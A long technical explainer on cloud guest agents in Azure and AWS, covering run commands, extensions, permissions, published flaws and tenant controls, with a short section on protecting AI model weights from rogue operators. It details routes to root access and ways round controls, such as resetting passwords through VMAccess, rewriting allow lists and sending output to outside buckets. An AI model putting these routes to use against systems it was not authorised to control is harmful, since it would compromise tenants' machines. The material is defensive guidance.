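# Cloud guest agents and management commands that run code inside customers' machines

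## How a cloud command becomes code running inside a rented machine

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Much of what they rent out is virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Many virtual machines can share one physical server. A customer can log in to a virtual machine from anywhere, install programs on it and use it much like a physical server on their own premises.

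A less familiar way into a rented machine is through the guest agent, a program that the cloud company supplies on all three clouds. It runs inside the customer's machine with very high privileges and takes instructions from the company's management systems. Anyone whose cloud account has the right permission can use the agent to run code in the machine, usually as its most powerful user and without a password for the machine. Administrators rely on this every day, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's cloud account can also use it, and the cloud company can too, at least in principle.

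### Host, guest, hypervisor and control plane

The operator runs the cloud and owns its physical machines, and the tenant rents from the operator. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the terms for the machines. The physical machine is the host. A hypervisor runs on the host, where it creates virtual machines and controls the traffic between them and the real processor, disks, memory and network cards. Each virtual machine, with its own operating system and applications, is a guest. The hypervisor confines every guest to its own share of the hardware, so tenants who don't know one another can use the same host.

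Tenants have no direct access to the hypervisor. They create, resize and delete machines through the control plane, which consists of the cloud's management interfaces and identity system. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* treats creating a virtual machine as a control-plane operation and using it afterwards, for instance over a remote desktop session, as a data-plane operation. The two are restricted separately. In Microsoft's example, a lock against deletion stops a user from deleting a database through the control plane but doesn't stop the same user from deleting the data in it with ordinary queries.

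A run command is a control-plane request that makes a guest agent execute a script. The request is a management operation, but the script runs as a process inside the guest, where a person would otherwise need a login. A tenant who reviews only the machine's user accounts and login keys will therefore miss the people who can get into it through the cloud's permission settings.

### One command, from request to result

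An administrator who wants to read the network settings of twenty Linux machines can do so directly with Azure Run Command or AWS Systems Manager Run Command. Google Cloud achieves a similar result mostly through scripts stored in a machine's settings. The details differ considerably between clouds, but the general process is the same.

The administrator first proves their identity to the control plane, for example by signing in to a web console. AWS also accepts run commands from the command line, from other software and from rules that fire automatically when an event occurs, so the sender is often a program with a standing credential.

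The control plane then checks whether this identity may run commands on these machines. Azure has a specific permission for this, and Microsoft says the built-in Virtual Machine Contributor role and higher roles include it. On AWS, a request from an identity without access to the machine ends with the status "AccessDenied". Security depends almost entirely on this check, because nothing inside the guest requires a password later.

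If the check passes, the cloud stores the command until the agent can receive it. According to AWS's *Understanding command statuses*, the command to twenty machines becomes twenty "invocations", each with its own status, and an invocation stays "Pending" until the agent receives it. In AWS's example, the service allows 600 seconds for delivery and 3,600 for execution, so the command can take up to 70 minutes before it times out. A command sent while an agent is down may therefore run when the agent comes back, after the sender has logged off.

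Next the agent collects the instruction. According to AWS's *Working with SSM Agent*, the company's agent processes requests from the cloud service, runs them as specified and sends back status information. Google Cloud's agent uses long polling, in which it sends a request and the server delays its reply until something has changed. Instructions therefore arrive almost instantly, although the agent starts every exchange.

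The script then runs, normally as root on Linux and as SYSTEM on Windows, the accounts with the highest privileges on each. Root can read practically any file, inspect the memory of other programs, add users and switch off security software. Azure's original run command always starts with this level of access, but Microsoft describes a newer version that lets the customer name a less privileged user. AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* states that anyone with permission to send commands to the agent has root or SYSTEM permissions on the machine. A cloud policy that lets someone send these commands therefore also gives them administrator access to the machine.

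Finally, the agent returns the script's exit code (a number, zero by convention for success) and some of its output, which Azure's original version cuts to the final 4,096 bytes. These reports can be misleading or missing. On AWS, a command can show "Success" even when a security policy on the machine kept the script from running, as long as the exit code was zero. Microsoft warns that a script on Azure may run to completion but return nothing if the guest cannot reach Azure's public addresses. The control plane's records are therefore more reliable evidence of who sent a command than of what the command did.

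The same route also delivers extensions, which are packages, such as monitoring tools, that a guest agent installs and runs on instructions from the control plane. On Google Cloud, a Google service sends the instructions, and a manager process in the guest installs the extension, updates it and reports on its health. Extensions have no built-in end time, unlike Azure's original type of run command, which can last at most 90 minutes.

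### Why the agents exist

Operators put agents in guests for ordinary reasons, such as setting up new machines. Tenants start thousands of copies of a single disk image that the operator publishes, and each copy has to become a distinct machine. On a Linux guest's first boot on Google Cloud, the agent generates the cryptographic keys that identify the machine to people logging in. It also records the machine's unique number and, at every boot, sets up the network interfaces.

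Guest agents also manage logins. When a tenant adds a login key to the settings of a Google Cloud machine running Linux, the agent creates the matching user account and gives it administrator rights, unless the tenant has switched to Google's central login system. On Windows, the agent sets and resets passwords. This lets a locked-out tenant regain access, because a program inside the guest has to change the password and the agent is already there with the privileges to do it. Microsoft recommends run commands for a related problem, when a network or configuration mistake has closed a machine's remote-login ports.

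The agent then handles patching and monitoring. Oracle's *Compute Instance Agent* describes much the same duties on Oracle's smaller cloud, where the agent's plugins collect performance metrics and install operating-system updates. These jobs can require several packages. Canonical's *Google agents installed on Ubuntu* lists four Google packages on the images that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, builds for Google's cloud. Tenants also use agents for more than maintenance. AWS mentions installing applications, joining machines to a Windows domain and saving the log files of a machine that is about to leave an automatically sized group.

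All of this works even if the machine accepts no connections from outside. Conventional remote login needs an open inbound port, a numbered channel on which the machine listens for connections, and anyone who can reach that port can try to log in. The agent instead opens an encrypted outbound connection, as a web browser does, and receives the instruction in the reply. Cloud firewalls generally allow replies to connections that the machine started.

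This improves the tenant's security, because they can manage the machine with every inbound port closed, leaving attackers on the internet no open port to connect to. It also means that a firewall that blocks all inbound traffic is little assurance that outsiders can't run code behind it. Blocking outbound traffic offers more protection, but not reliably. On Azure, the warning about missing results implies that the block may stop a script's output from leaving the machine without stopping the script itself.

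### Metadata and the serial console

Two other channels connect the control plane to the guest. One is the metadata service, an address reachable only from inside the guest, where the operator publishes the machine's settings, keys and scripts. Google Cloud runs a small web server for this alongside every machine. A tenant can use the control plane to add a startup script to the metadata. Google Cloud then copies the script to the machine and runs it as root when the machine boots, according to its *Use startup scripts on Linux VMs*. Someone with permission to edit that setting can therefore do about as much as someone with permission to send a run command, but the script runs only after a restart. Startup scripts need software in the guest. Google Cloud's *About startup scripts* notes that all of the company's public images include this software, but a tenant who builds a custom image has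 to install it by hand. A tenant can therefore run a machine without an agent, but loses the functions that depend on it.

The serial console is a text terminal attached to the guest's virtual serial port, which imitates the socket where administrators used to plug in a screen and keyboard. The port is part of the simulated hardware, so the console works even when the guest's network is broken or its agent has crashed. It usually shows the boot messages and then a login prompt, so a user tends to need both a cloud permission and an account on the guest, whereas a run command needs only the permission.

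### Who might use the path

Most commands come from the tenant's own staff and software. The problem here is people and programs with more permission than they need. For example, a junior engineer may have rights over production machines, or a deployment program may be able to run anything on any machine because nobody narrowed its permissions. AWS suggests labelling machines and tying permissions to the labels, so that junior engineers can send commands only to test servers and a smaller group of lead engineers can also send them to production servers.

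The control plane cannot tell an intruder with stolen credentials from their real owner. The attack needs no software flaw, and neither the firewall nor the guest's passwords block it. The damage depends on how much the stolen identity was allowed to do and how soon somebody notices commands that the real owner did not send.

A tenant's permission settings offer little protection against the cloud operator itself, because the operator runs the identity system and enforces those settings. It also runs the service that sends the agent its instructions, and in most cases it wrote the agent. Operators have internal controls over their own employees, but tenants mostly have to take these on trust. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says that outsiders can find such controls difficult to verify, though it adds that a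 third party checked the ones in AWS's server design. The operator also controls the hypervisor, so it may not need an agent to run code in a tenant's machine. A single rogue employee might still need one, if they have access to the management service but not to the hosts.

How much this matters depends on what the machine holds, which for an AI company may be a model worth stealing. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, up to a few trillion of them in the largest models, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They ordinarily sit unencrypted in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, because every calculation needs their actual values. Encrypting that memory would also slow each access prohibitively, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026).

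People who accept these facts still disagree about what a tenant should do. Researchers at the security company Wiz, whose catalogue of agents is the subject of Dark Reading's *Beware the 'Secret Agent' Cloud Middleware* (2022), regard unannounced agents as a danger in themselves, because tenants do not monitor privileged software they do not know they have. AWS and others who consider the agent useful advise keeping it, with strict permissions and a log of every command. Sceptics argue that removing the agent gains little while the operator controls the host, because the hypervisor on an ordinary machine can read a model's weights during use anyway, as Asad and Grunseid point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That objection is weaker for a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. A fourth view is that a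 confidential VM should carry no operator agent at all, a measure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the ways to restrict an operator's access.

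## How Azure runs code inside a virtual machine

Azure's guest agent is the Azure VM Agent, which has separate versions for Linux and Windows. It delivers run commands, password resets and monitoring tools to the guest as extensions. Anyone who can change a machine's list of intended extensions can therefore run code on it as root or SYSTEM. Several Azure permissions allow this, including some whose names don't suggest it.

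### The agents on Linux and Windows

Most tenants don't have to install the agent themselves, because it comes with the disk image. According to Microsoft's *Azure Linux VM Agent overview*, the providers of all Linux distributions that Microsoft endorses for Azure include the agent in their images and package repositories. Microsoft's *Virtual machine extensions and features for Windows* explains that the agent also comes with Windows images in the Azure Marketplace, Azure's catalogue of ready-made software. Tenants who build their own images can install it manually.

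The Linux agent runs as root. When a machine first starts, the agent creates the user account, installs the login keys, sets the machine's name and prepares its temporary disk. It reads most of the settings from a virtual DVD that Azure attaches at boot. On Ubuntu, a separate program, cloud-init, does much of this set-up instead, and the agent mainly handles extensions.

The Linux agent can also send data out of the guest. Since version 2.7 it has compressed some diagnostic logs and uploaded them to the machine's host, where Microsoft's engineers and support staff can retrieve them to investigate problems. Tenants can turn this off in the agent's configuration file.

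The Windows agent runs as Local System, the account that the previous section called SYSTEM. Microsoft lists its three background services as RDAgent, Windows Azure Guest Agent and Microsoft Azure Telemetry Service. The code that sets up a new Windows machine is separate from the agent, so a tenant can uninstall the agent after setup. Microsoft offers no way to turn off the agent's automatic updates on Windows, whereas on Linux one line in the configuration file stops them.

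### The channel to the host

The agent gets its instructions from the guest's physical host. It sends requests to 168.63.129.16, which Microsoft's *Azure IP address 168.63.129.16 overview* describes as a virtual address of the host node. The address is the same in every region, and it is public because a private address could clash with one that a tenant had chosen for its own network. Azure also uses the address for services unrelated to extensions, such as looking up domain names and checking the health of machines behind a load balancer.

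The agent connects there to WireServer on port 80, which gives it its configuration, and to the HostGAPlugin on port 32526. The HostGAPlugin also supplies extension settings and can relay the agent's traffic to Azure's storage, so the agent can download extension packages and upload status reports even if the guest has no network route to that storage.

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, worked out the exchange on Linux machines. According to Litvak's *CVE-2021-27075* (2021), adding an extension changes a configuration file in the fabric controller, the Azure software that manages hosts and the machines on them. The agent polls constantly for changes. The interval is six seconds in *Microsoft Azure Linux Agent Configuration*, a copy of the agent's settings file distributed by DragonFly BSD, a small Unix-like operating system. The agent receives a "goal state", a document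 with links to the machine's current configurations. It follows the link to the extension configuration, downloads any package that the machine lacks, and runs it.

Azure's network security groups, which are its cloud firewall rules, don't apply to the agent's traffic through the host on these two ports, and neither do routes that the tenant defines. So the agent can still receive instructions after a tenant cuts the machine off from the internet and from every other machine they own. Only a firewall inside the guest can block the address, and blocking it makes extensions fail.

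Instructions travel through the host, but Microsoft says that returning results requires a connection to Azure's public addresses on port 443. This difference probably explains the missing script output mentioned earlier.

### What an extension consists of

Microsoft or another company, such as the monitoring firm Datadog, publishes an extension as a package in Azure's storage. The package contains a handler, the program that the agent starts to install, enable, update or remove the extension. The handler runs with high privileges because it usually installs software or changes the system's configuration.

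Whoever adds the extension can supply settings with it. Ordinary settings are part of the machine's configuration in the control plane, so people with permission to view that configuration can generally read them. Azure encrypts protected settings, and only the target machine can decrypt them. The fabric controller creates a certificate for this and passes it to the agent. In one of Microsoft's examples, a script's command line contains an administrator password, and the fix is to move the command line from the ordinary settings to the protected ones.

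After running the handler, the agent reports a status. Azure keeps two records, a "model view" of the extensions the tenant configured and an "instance view" of the versions that are running. Microsoft recommends using the instance view to find out what a machine contains. The status also separates deployment from execution, because the script inside an extension can fail even if Azure deploys the extension successfully.

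Most extensions have 20 minutes to deploy, and a few, including the custom script extension, have 90. These limits apply only to deployment. If an extension fails to deploy, Azure won't install new ones on that machine until someone resolves the failure.

Azure updates extensions automatically, but it installs an available update only after something else about the machine's configuration changes, such as its size, disks or other extensions. A machine whose configuration stays the same may therefore run an old version for a long time. Tenants can decline minor updates when they add an extension, but not hotfixes that carry security or other important repairs. An extension can also install other software that the tenant never chose, as happened with OMI, the management program that contained the OMIGOD flaws of 2021.

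Two extensions give their user full control of a virtual machine. The Custom Script extension downloads a script from a storage account or a site such as GitHub and runs it in the guest. It is intended for configuring new machines in ways that Azure's other tools don't cover. The VMAccess extension resets an administrator's password and, on Windows, can re-enable remote desktop. Someone who uses VMAccess still has to log in afterwards, which requires a network connection to the machine.

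### The two forms of Run Command

Run Command is a more convenient way to run a script than the Custom Script extension, and it depends on the same agent. Microsoft recommends the original form, which it calls "action" Run Command, for small, one-off jobs such as reading a setting or diagnosing a fault. Microsoft's *Public preview* (2021) introduced a second form, managed Run Command, in November of that year. This form suits recurring scripts and scripts that have to run during machine setup.

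An action command is a single request that leaves no lasting object in the control plane. A managed command is a resource, like a disk or a network card, that the tenant can include in a deployment template, inspect later and delete. Most of the differences in the table follow from this distinction.

| | Action Run Command | Managed Run Command |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | At most 90 minutes | 90 minutes by default, but the tenant can allow hours or days |
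| Scripts at once | One | Several in parallel or in a set order, with a cap of 25 commands |
| Output | Last 4,096 bytes, after the script ends | Last 4 KB while the script runs, and the full output to the tenant's storage on request |
| Account | Root or SYSTEM | Root or SYSTEM, unless the tenant names another user |
| Stopping a script | Not possible | Deleting the command ends the script |
| Where to send it from | Web portal, command line or other software | Command line or other software, but not the portal |

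Action commands take at least about 20 seconds and can't ask the user for input. Besides running any script the sender supplies, the Windows version offers a menu of ready-made ones. Some only display information, such as the network configuration. Others change the machine's security, such as by enabling a disabled local Administrator account, turning off automatic Windows updates, or moving remote desktop to another port and opening the firewall for it. Administrators can have good reasons to make these changes, and an intruder would find them useful too, but the menu is mostly a convenience because the sender can already run any script.

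The managed form has some security advantages. Microsoft's *Run scripts in your Linux VM by using managed Run Commands* describes protected parameters for passwords and keys. The option to run a script as a less privileged user helps less, because the sender has to ask for it, so it limits careful administrators but does little against an intruder. The managed form also lets scripts run much longer. The default limit on Linux is 90 minutes, which the sender can extend, and Microsoft's *Run scripts in your Windows VM by using managed Run Commands* gives the same terms for Windows.

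Run Command is an extension that Azure installs the first time somebody uses it. A tenant can remove the extension, and Microsoft suggests doing so to fix certain faults, but the next command reinstalls it. To prevent run commands, a tenant has to restrict the permission to send them or stop the agent from accepting extensions.

### Permissions, and the role that amounts to root

The two forms of Run Command have separate permissions. The action form requires Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action, and Microsoft lists Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/write for the managed form. If a company writes its own role and leaves out only the action permission, people with that role can still run scripts through managed commands or, if the role also lets them add extensions, through the Custom Script extension. People with the built-in Reader role can list the ready-made commands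 and view their details but can't run them.

The built-in Virtual Machine Contributor role includes both Run Command permissions and the right to add extensions. Azure's short description says that the role lets its holder manage virtual machines "but not access to them". This most likely means that the holder can't assign roles to other people. The holder can still get into the machines. Even without an account on a machine, they can send it a script that runs as root and creates one, or reset the administrator's password with VMAccess.

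Microsoft is more direct about a similar role in Azure Arc, a service for managing machines outside Azure through Azure's control plane. Its *Control access and extension security for Arc-enabled servers* says that the role that can deploy extensions "effectively grants root or administrator access" to the server. It recommends treating the role like a local administrator's password and granting it only for short periods, with approval. A second Arc role can only enrol new servers, so an automated enrolment program doesn't need the right to run code on them. The same caution applies to Virtual Machine Contributor, since extensions on ordinary Azure machines also run with high privileges.

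### Installing extensions across a fleet

Azure Policy can add extensions to many machines at once. It applies rules across one or more entire subscriptions, the units in which Azure groups and bills a tenant's resources. Some rules only report machines that lack an extension. For example, Microsoft supplies a rule that checks whether Windows machines in Azure Arc have an extension that monitors files for suspicious changes. Other rules install the missing extension.

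Companies use such rules so that every machine gets the same security software, including machines created later. An engineer who creates a machine may find extensions on it that another department chose. Anyone with write access to these rules may therefore be able to put software on every machine in the subscription without sending a command to any of them. The rule needs an identity that is allowed to install extensions, but a large company will often have one already.

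### The serial console

To use Azure's serial console, a tenant turns on boot diagnostics, which records a machine's startup messages, and opens the console in the web portal. The guest also has to provide a terminal on its serial port. On Linux, the agent can redirect the console to that port. Windows uses Emergency Management Services, which a tenant can enable with one of the ready-made run commands.

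Opening the console requires the Virtual Machine Contributor role or higher, and the user then normally needs a guest password to log in. Many Linux machines accept only SSH keys and have no account with a password, so nobody can log in at the console's prompt.

The password offers limited protection, however, because the same role can set one with VMAccess. Some Linux images also have a recovery mode that is available from the console during a restart and requires no password. The password requirement is most useful when the tenant has turned extensions off and nobody can set a password through the agent. Tenants can also disable the console for one machine, by turning off boot diagnostics, or for the whole subscription.

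### Limits that a tenant can set

Azure offers several ways to restrict extensions. They differ mainly in where the check happens, and therefore in who can remove it.

In the control plane, a tenant can give fewer people the roles described above. They can also turn off extension operations for a machine that currently has no extensions. Since Run Command arrives as an extension, this should stop run commands too. But a Virtual Machine Contributor can change the machine's configuration, which includes this setting, so an intruder with that role could turn extension operations back on.

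Azure Policy can also block specific extensions. Microsoft's *Use Azure Policy to restrict extensions installation on Linux VMs* gives the Custom Script and VMAccess extensions as examples. The rule applies to requests that create or change an extension. An action Run Command is a different kind of request, so the rule probably doesn't block it, and a tenant would have to restrict the Run Command permission separately. People who can edit policies can also remove the rule.

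The Linux agent's configuration file, inside the guest, has a setting that turns all extension handling on or off. According to a comment in the file, it should stay on unless the tenant can do without password resets, backup and monitoring. Once it is off, someone with only a cloud permission can't easily turn it back on, because the agent will no longer run anything they send. They would need another way into the machine, such as the serial console.

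Azure Arc has much finer controls of this kind. Its agent, the Connected Machine agent, installs the same extensions that Azure virtual machines use, and Microsoft offers Run Command for Arc machines as a preview. An administrator on the server can give the agent an allow list of the only extensions it may install, or a block list of extensions to reject. If somebody requests a forbidden extension, the agent doesn't install it and reports a failure to Azure. Microsoft says even a user with the highest Azure roles, Owner or Global Administrator, can't override these lists from the cloud.

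Microsoft prefers allow lists because they also block extensions that don't exist yet. With an empty allow list, the agent stays connected but installs nothing. Monitor mode is a simpler option that permits only monitoring and security extensions and blocks any that could run arbitrary scripts. Microsoft maintains the list for this mode and adds to it over time, so a tenant who chooses it relies on Microsoft's judgement about future extensions. That may be fine for most companies, but it defeats the purpose for a tenant who is worried about the operator.

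Arc's local controls don't remove extensions installed before the controls were set, and a root user on the server can change the controls. Extensions run with the same privileges, so they can change them too. An allow list that includes the Custom Script extension gives very little protection, because a cloud user could send a script that rewrites the list.

| Control | Where the check happens | Who can undo it |
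|---|---|---|
| Azure roles | Control plane | People who can assign roles |
| Turning off extension operations | Control plane | People who can change the machine's configuration |
| Azure Policy rule against named extensions | Control plane | People who can edit policies |
| Linux agent's extension switch | Guest | Root users on the machine |
| Arc allow list, block list or monitor mode | Guest | Administrators on the server, and any extension with enough privileges |

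Only the checks inside the guest give much protection against a stolen cloud administrator account. The best of them began on machines outside Azure, and Microsoft has been adding similar checks to the Linux agent on Azure's own machines. In early 2026 the agent's release notes, *github Azure/WALinuxAgent pre-v2.15.1.3*, still described extension policies as work in progress and limited checks of extensions' digital signatures to confidential VMs. The notes for a later version, *github Azure/WALinuxAgent pre-v2.16.0.2*, list both policies and signature checks as features, with signatures checked where a policy requires it. A check on the agent's own signature was still disabled. Fedora's *WALinuxAgent* lists the new version for Fedora Linux 44 and 45 and an older one for Fedora 43.

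### Flaws in the host channel

The host can identify which virtual machine sent a request, but not which program inside it. For years Azure therefore trusted all software in a guest with the machine's secrets. The main restriction was a firewall rule inside the guest that let only root reach WireServer. WireServer still answered requests that bypassed the rule.

Litvak found two mistakes that together broke this arrangement on Linux. WireServer gave out the keys for protected settings without checking that the request came from the real agent. The firewall rule also didn't cover a second address for the same service, or programs in containers, which are isolated packages of software that share one machine. An ordinary user could therefore read the protected settings of any extension. This was especially serious for VMAccess, which left administrator passwords in its settings after using them.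 A user who obtained one could take over the machine, and perhaps others with the same password.

The flaw became public on 9 March 2021, according to GCVE's *Azure Virtual Machine Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Microsoft fixed it by reworking the extension mechanism on Linux, and tenants didn't have to do anything.

Three years later, McClendon, McNamara and Paullus (2024) described a closely related problem in Azure's service for Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers on groups of machines. *"WireServing" Up Credentials* reported that in clusters with certain network settings, a program in a container could reach both WireServer and the HostGAPlugin without root privileges. It could recover the script that had set up the underlying machine, and this script contained credentials for joining the cluster. An attacker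 could use those credentials to impersonate the cluster's machines and read the secrets of all the workloads running on them. The researchers, from Google's security company Mandiant, published their findings on 19 August 2024, after Microsoft had fixed the underlying issue.

Microsoft's more general answer is the Metadata Security Protocol, which covers WireServer and the metadata service. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced its general availability on 19 November 2025. The protocol requires a second agent in the guest, the Guest Proxy Agent, which shares a secret key with the host. This agent intercepts each request, finds out from the operating system which program made it, and signs the request with the key if that program is on a list of permitted ones. The host rejects unsigned requests, including those from programs that bypass the agent.

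The protocol is off by default to avoid breaking existing software, since nearly every Azure machine uses the metadata service, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about MSP*. Microsoft's *MSP feature configuration* recommends starting in an audit mode, which records suspicious requests but lets them through. Microsoft lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and later among the systems that can't use the protocol. On Ubuntu, the second agent comes in a package that Canonical builds (Jehudi, 2025, *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*).

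Even when enabled, the protocol protects the machine's secrets only from other software in the same guest. It doesn't stop someone with the right cloud permission from running a script, because the real agent fetches that script in the normal way.

### Flaws in the agents and extensions

Researchers have also found flaws in the agents themselves. The security company Tenable reported in *Windows Azure Guest Agent Privilege Escalation* (2022) that any administrator on a Windows machine could replace the agent's program file, and so run their own code as SYSTEM whenever the agent started. Tenable rated the risk as low because an administrator can usually become SYSTEM in other ways, but pointed out that an attacker could use the flaw on machines where administrators aren't allowed to create or change services. Microsoft closed the case as "by-design" on 1 June 2022 and issued no patch.

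The Arc agent has had more serious flaws. Cymulate, another security company, found that the agent's services on Windows start late and exchange sensitive information over an unencrypted local connection. An ordinary user's program could start first, take the place of the service that handles the machine's cloud identity, and send false answers to the rest of the agent. The user could then gain SYSTEM privileges, use the machine's permissions in Azure, or connect the machine to their own Azure account. Cymulate reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in version 1.61 on 10 March 2026. Two months earlier, Microsoft had disclosed a memory error in the same agent that also let a local user gain privileges. GCVE's *Azure Connected Machine Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) lists versions before 1.60.03293.2680 as affected.

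The official records make it easy to confuse the two agents. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-26117*, the public entry for the flaw that Cymulate found, names the "Azure Windows Virtual Machine Agent", but the title of Microsoft's advisory names the Arc agent. The same mismatch appears in CIRCL's *Azure Connected Machine Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), a record of an access-control flaw from September 2025. A tenant who relies on the description alone could check the wrong software.

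Extensions add their own flaws, which the slow update process can leave unpatched. In February 2025 Microsoft disclosed a privilege-escalation flaw in the extension for Network Watcher, its network-diagnosis tool. Tenants with automatic updates did not need to act, but the others had to update by hand, according to Microsoft's *Azure Network Watcher VM Extension Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). A flaw in the Azure Monitor Agent, disclosed on 11 August 2026, let an attacker who already had high privileges inject commands over the network. It affects versions of the Linux extension before 1.43, according to Lutra Security's *Azure Monitor Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft's *CVE-2026-47299 Azure Monitor Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* says customers must act to resolve it, which they can do only if they know the extension is on their machines.

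## How AWS runs code inside a virtual machine

AWS calls its virtual machine service EC2. Its guest agent is the Systems Manager Agent, or SSM Agent, named after the management service that sends it instructions. Many EC2 disk images include the agent, as Azure's images include theirs. Azure's agent accepts instructions from the first boot, but the SSM Agent usually stays inactive until the tenant gives the machine itself permission to use Systems Manager.

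### Which machines have the agent

Amazon's Windows images were the first to include the agent, and Amazon Linux followed in October 2017, according to AWS's *The Amazon EC2 Systems Manager Agent is Now Pre-Installed on Amazon Linux* (2017). AWS's *Find AMIs with the SSM Agent preinstalled* now also lists Ubuntu Server from version 16.04, AlmaLinux, recent versions of macOS and the images for AWS's container services. Other images from AWS or its marketplace may also contain the agent.

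Tenants who use Red Hat or CentOS images have to install the agent themselves. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about SUSE Linux. Its list of images with the agent preinstalled includes version 15.3 and later, but a troubleshooting guide tells tenants to install the agent by hand. The only reliable way to tell whether the agent is installed is to check inside the machine.

Like Azure's agent, the SSM Agent has root or SYSTEM privileges. AWS publishes the agent's source code, so tenants can inspect it or build a modified copy, though AWS doesn't support modified copies.

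### Network access and permission for the machine

To receive commands, the agent must reach Systems Manager over outbound HTTPS on port 443. The tenant can send this traffic over the internet or through private endpoints, which are addresses inside the tenant's own network that lead to AWS services. AWS's *Improve the security of EC2 instances by using VPC endpoints* recommends the endpoints. With them, a machine that has no internet access may still receive commands.

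AWS's channel is ordinary network traffic rather than a path through the host like Azure's, so a tenant can block it with cloud firewall rules, which even a root user inside the guest can't change.

The machine also needs permission. AWS's identity system, IAM, gives people and machines permissions through roles they can take on temporarily. A tenant attaches a role to a machine through an "instance profile". The agent collects temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service and uses them to prove to Systems Manager which machine it is on. According to AWS's *Configure instance permissions required for Systems Manager*, Systems Manager by default has no permission to act on a tenant's machines. A new machine without a role may therefore have an agent running as root that can't fetch commands.

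Other programs in the guest can usually get the same credentials from the metadata service, so a role with broad permissions is a risk in itself. cloudonaut's blog post *AWS SSM is a trojan horse* criticised the policy that AWS's documentation used to suggest for letting machines read and write every storage bucket. AWS's instructions now use a narrower policy, AmazonSSMManagedInstanceCore.

### Default Host Management Configuration

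Attaching a role to every machine is tedious, and people forget to do it. In February 2023, AWS (2023) introduced Default Host Management Configuration, which authorises all eligible machines in an account, including ones the tenant creates later. AWS's *Managing EC2 instances automatically with Default Host Management Configuration* explains that an administrator has to turn it on separately in each region, AWS's term for a geographic area with its own data centres. The machines need version 3.2.582.0 or later of the agent and must use version 2 of the metadata service, which requires programs to obtain a token before reading anything. The change can take up to 30 minutes to reach them.

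This method has one security advantage over an instance role. AWS's *Learn technical details about the SSM Agent* says that on Linux the agent keeps the resulting credentials in a file only root can read. Programs without root access therefore can't read them.

Despite its name, the setting is off by default. But Systems Manager's newer console uses it to connect machines across a company's accounts and regions, and customers could not choose to leave it out until May 2025 (AWS, 2025). An engineer who has never attached a role to a machine may therefore find its agent active because another team set up the console.

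The account-wide setting can also keep a machine connected after a tenant tries to disconnect it. The agent looks for credentials in several places and tries this setting last, after the instance role, so if a tenant removes the role, the agent can fall back on the setting where it is on. Even where it is off, AWS's *Reference* warns that the agent may stay connected for up to an hour after the machine loses its permission. Stopping the agent inside the guest is quicker.

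An agent that can't authenticate enters what AWS calls hibernation. It retries every five minutes at first, then less often, down to once an hour by default, and resumes normal work when a connection succeeds. Anyone who can attach a suitable role to the machine, or turn on the account-wide setting, can therefore activate a dormant agent. AWS advises customers to reserve the setting for administrators and publishes example policies that do so. The agent also works on machines outside EC2, and the security company Mitiga has shown that an intruder with root access can use this capability to control a machine from their own AWS account.

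AWS requires both the sender and the machine to have permission. Azure's agent needs no role of its own, so a person with the right Azure permission can send a run command to any machine whose agent is running and accepts extensions. A forgotten agent is therefore less dangerous on AWS than on Azure, though a tenant who turns on Default Host Management Configuration gives up most of this advantage.

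### SSM documents and Run Command

Every AWS run command uses an SSM document, a template that lists the steps and the parameters the sender can fill in. Each step uses a plugin, a component of the agent that does one kind of job, such as running a shell script or installing a package. AWS supplies many documents, whose names begin with "AWS-", and tenants can write their own. To run an arbitrary script, the sender picks one of AWS's general-purpose script documents and passes the script as a parameter.

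The sender then chooses the machines, either by listing up to 50 identifiers or by tag, a label that the tenant attaches to cloud resources. One command can use up to five tag keys with five values each, according to AWS's *Run commands at scale*. A machine has to match every key, but only one value per key. In AWS's example, a command for the departments Finance and Marketing and the server roles WebServer and Database reaches the web and database servers of both departments.

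A tag can match far more machines than the sender expects, so Systems Manager limits the pace. It sends the command to one machine, waits for an acknowledgement, sends it to two more and speeds up from there, with at most 50 machines running it at once by default. It also stops sending after the first error unless the sender allows more. If the sender allows errors on 10% of 50 machines, Systems Manager stops sending at the sixth error, although machines that have already started will finish. These limits can keep a faulty script from breaking a whole fleet, but they offer little protection against an intruder because whoever sends the command sets them.

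After receiving the command, the agent runs the document's steps and by default returns the first 24,000 characters of output, according to AWS's *Configuring Amazon CloudWatch Logs for Run Command*. Long output may therefore be missing the final error message. Azure's action Run Command cuts off the beginning instead.

The sender can have the full output saved to a bucket in S3, AWS's storage service, or to CloudWatch Logs. The machine's role needs permission to write there. AWS's *How do I configure Run Command to send output* describes how to use a bucket that belongs to a different AWS account. This suits companies that collect results centrally, but an intruder could use it to take data out of the account. A tenant can reduce that risk by limiting which buckets the machine's role can write to.

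### Interactive sessions and repeated commands

Session Manager lets a user open an interactive shell on a machine from a web browser or the command line. The agent carries the user's typed text and the machine's output over its outbound connection, so the machine needs no open inbound port and the user needs no login key. Many companies use Session Manager instead of SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins to Linux machines. AWS's HyperPod service for GPU clusters also relies on it.

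A session normally runs as ssm-user, an account that the agent creates the first time someone opens a session. On Linux, ssm-user has no password but can run any command as root. Tenants can remove these administrator rights, as AWS's *Step 7* explains, but Run Command scripts will still run as root. The ssm-user account remains on the machine after a tenant uninstalls the agent.

Session Manager can also forward network connections. For example, a user can reach a database through a machine on the same private network without opening a shell on that machine. Tenants may therefore allow port forwarding for people who aren't supposed to administer the machine.

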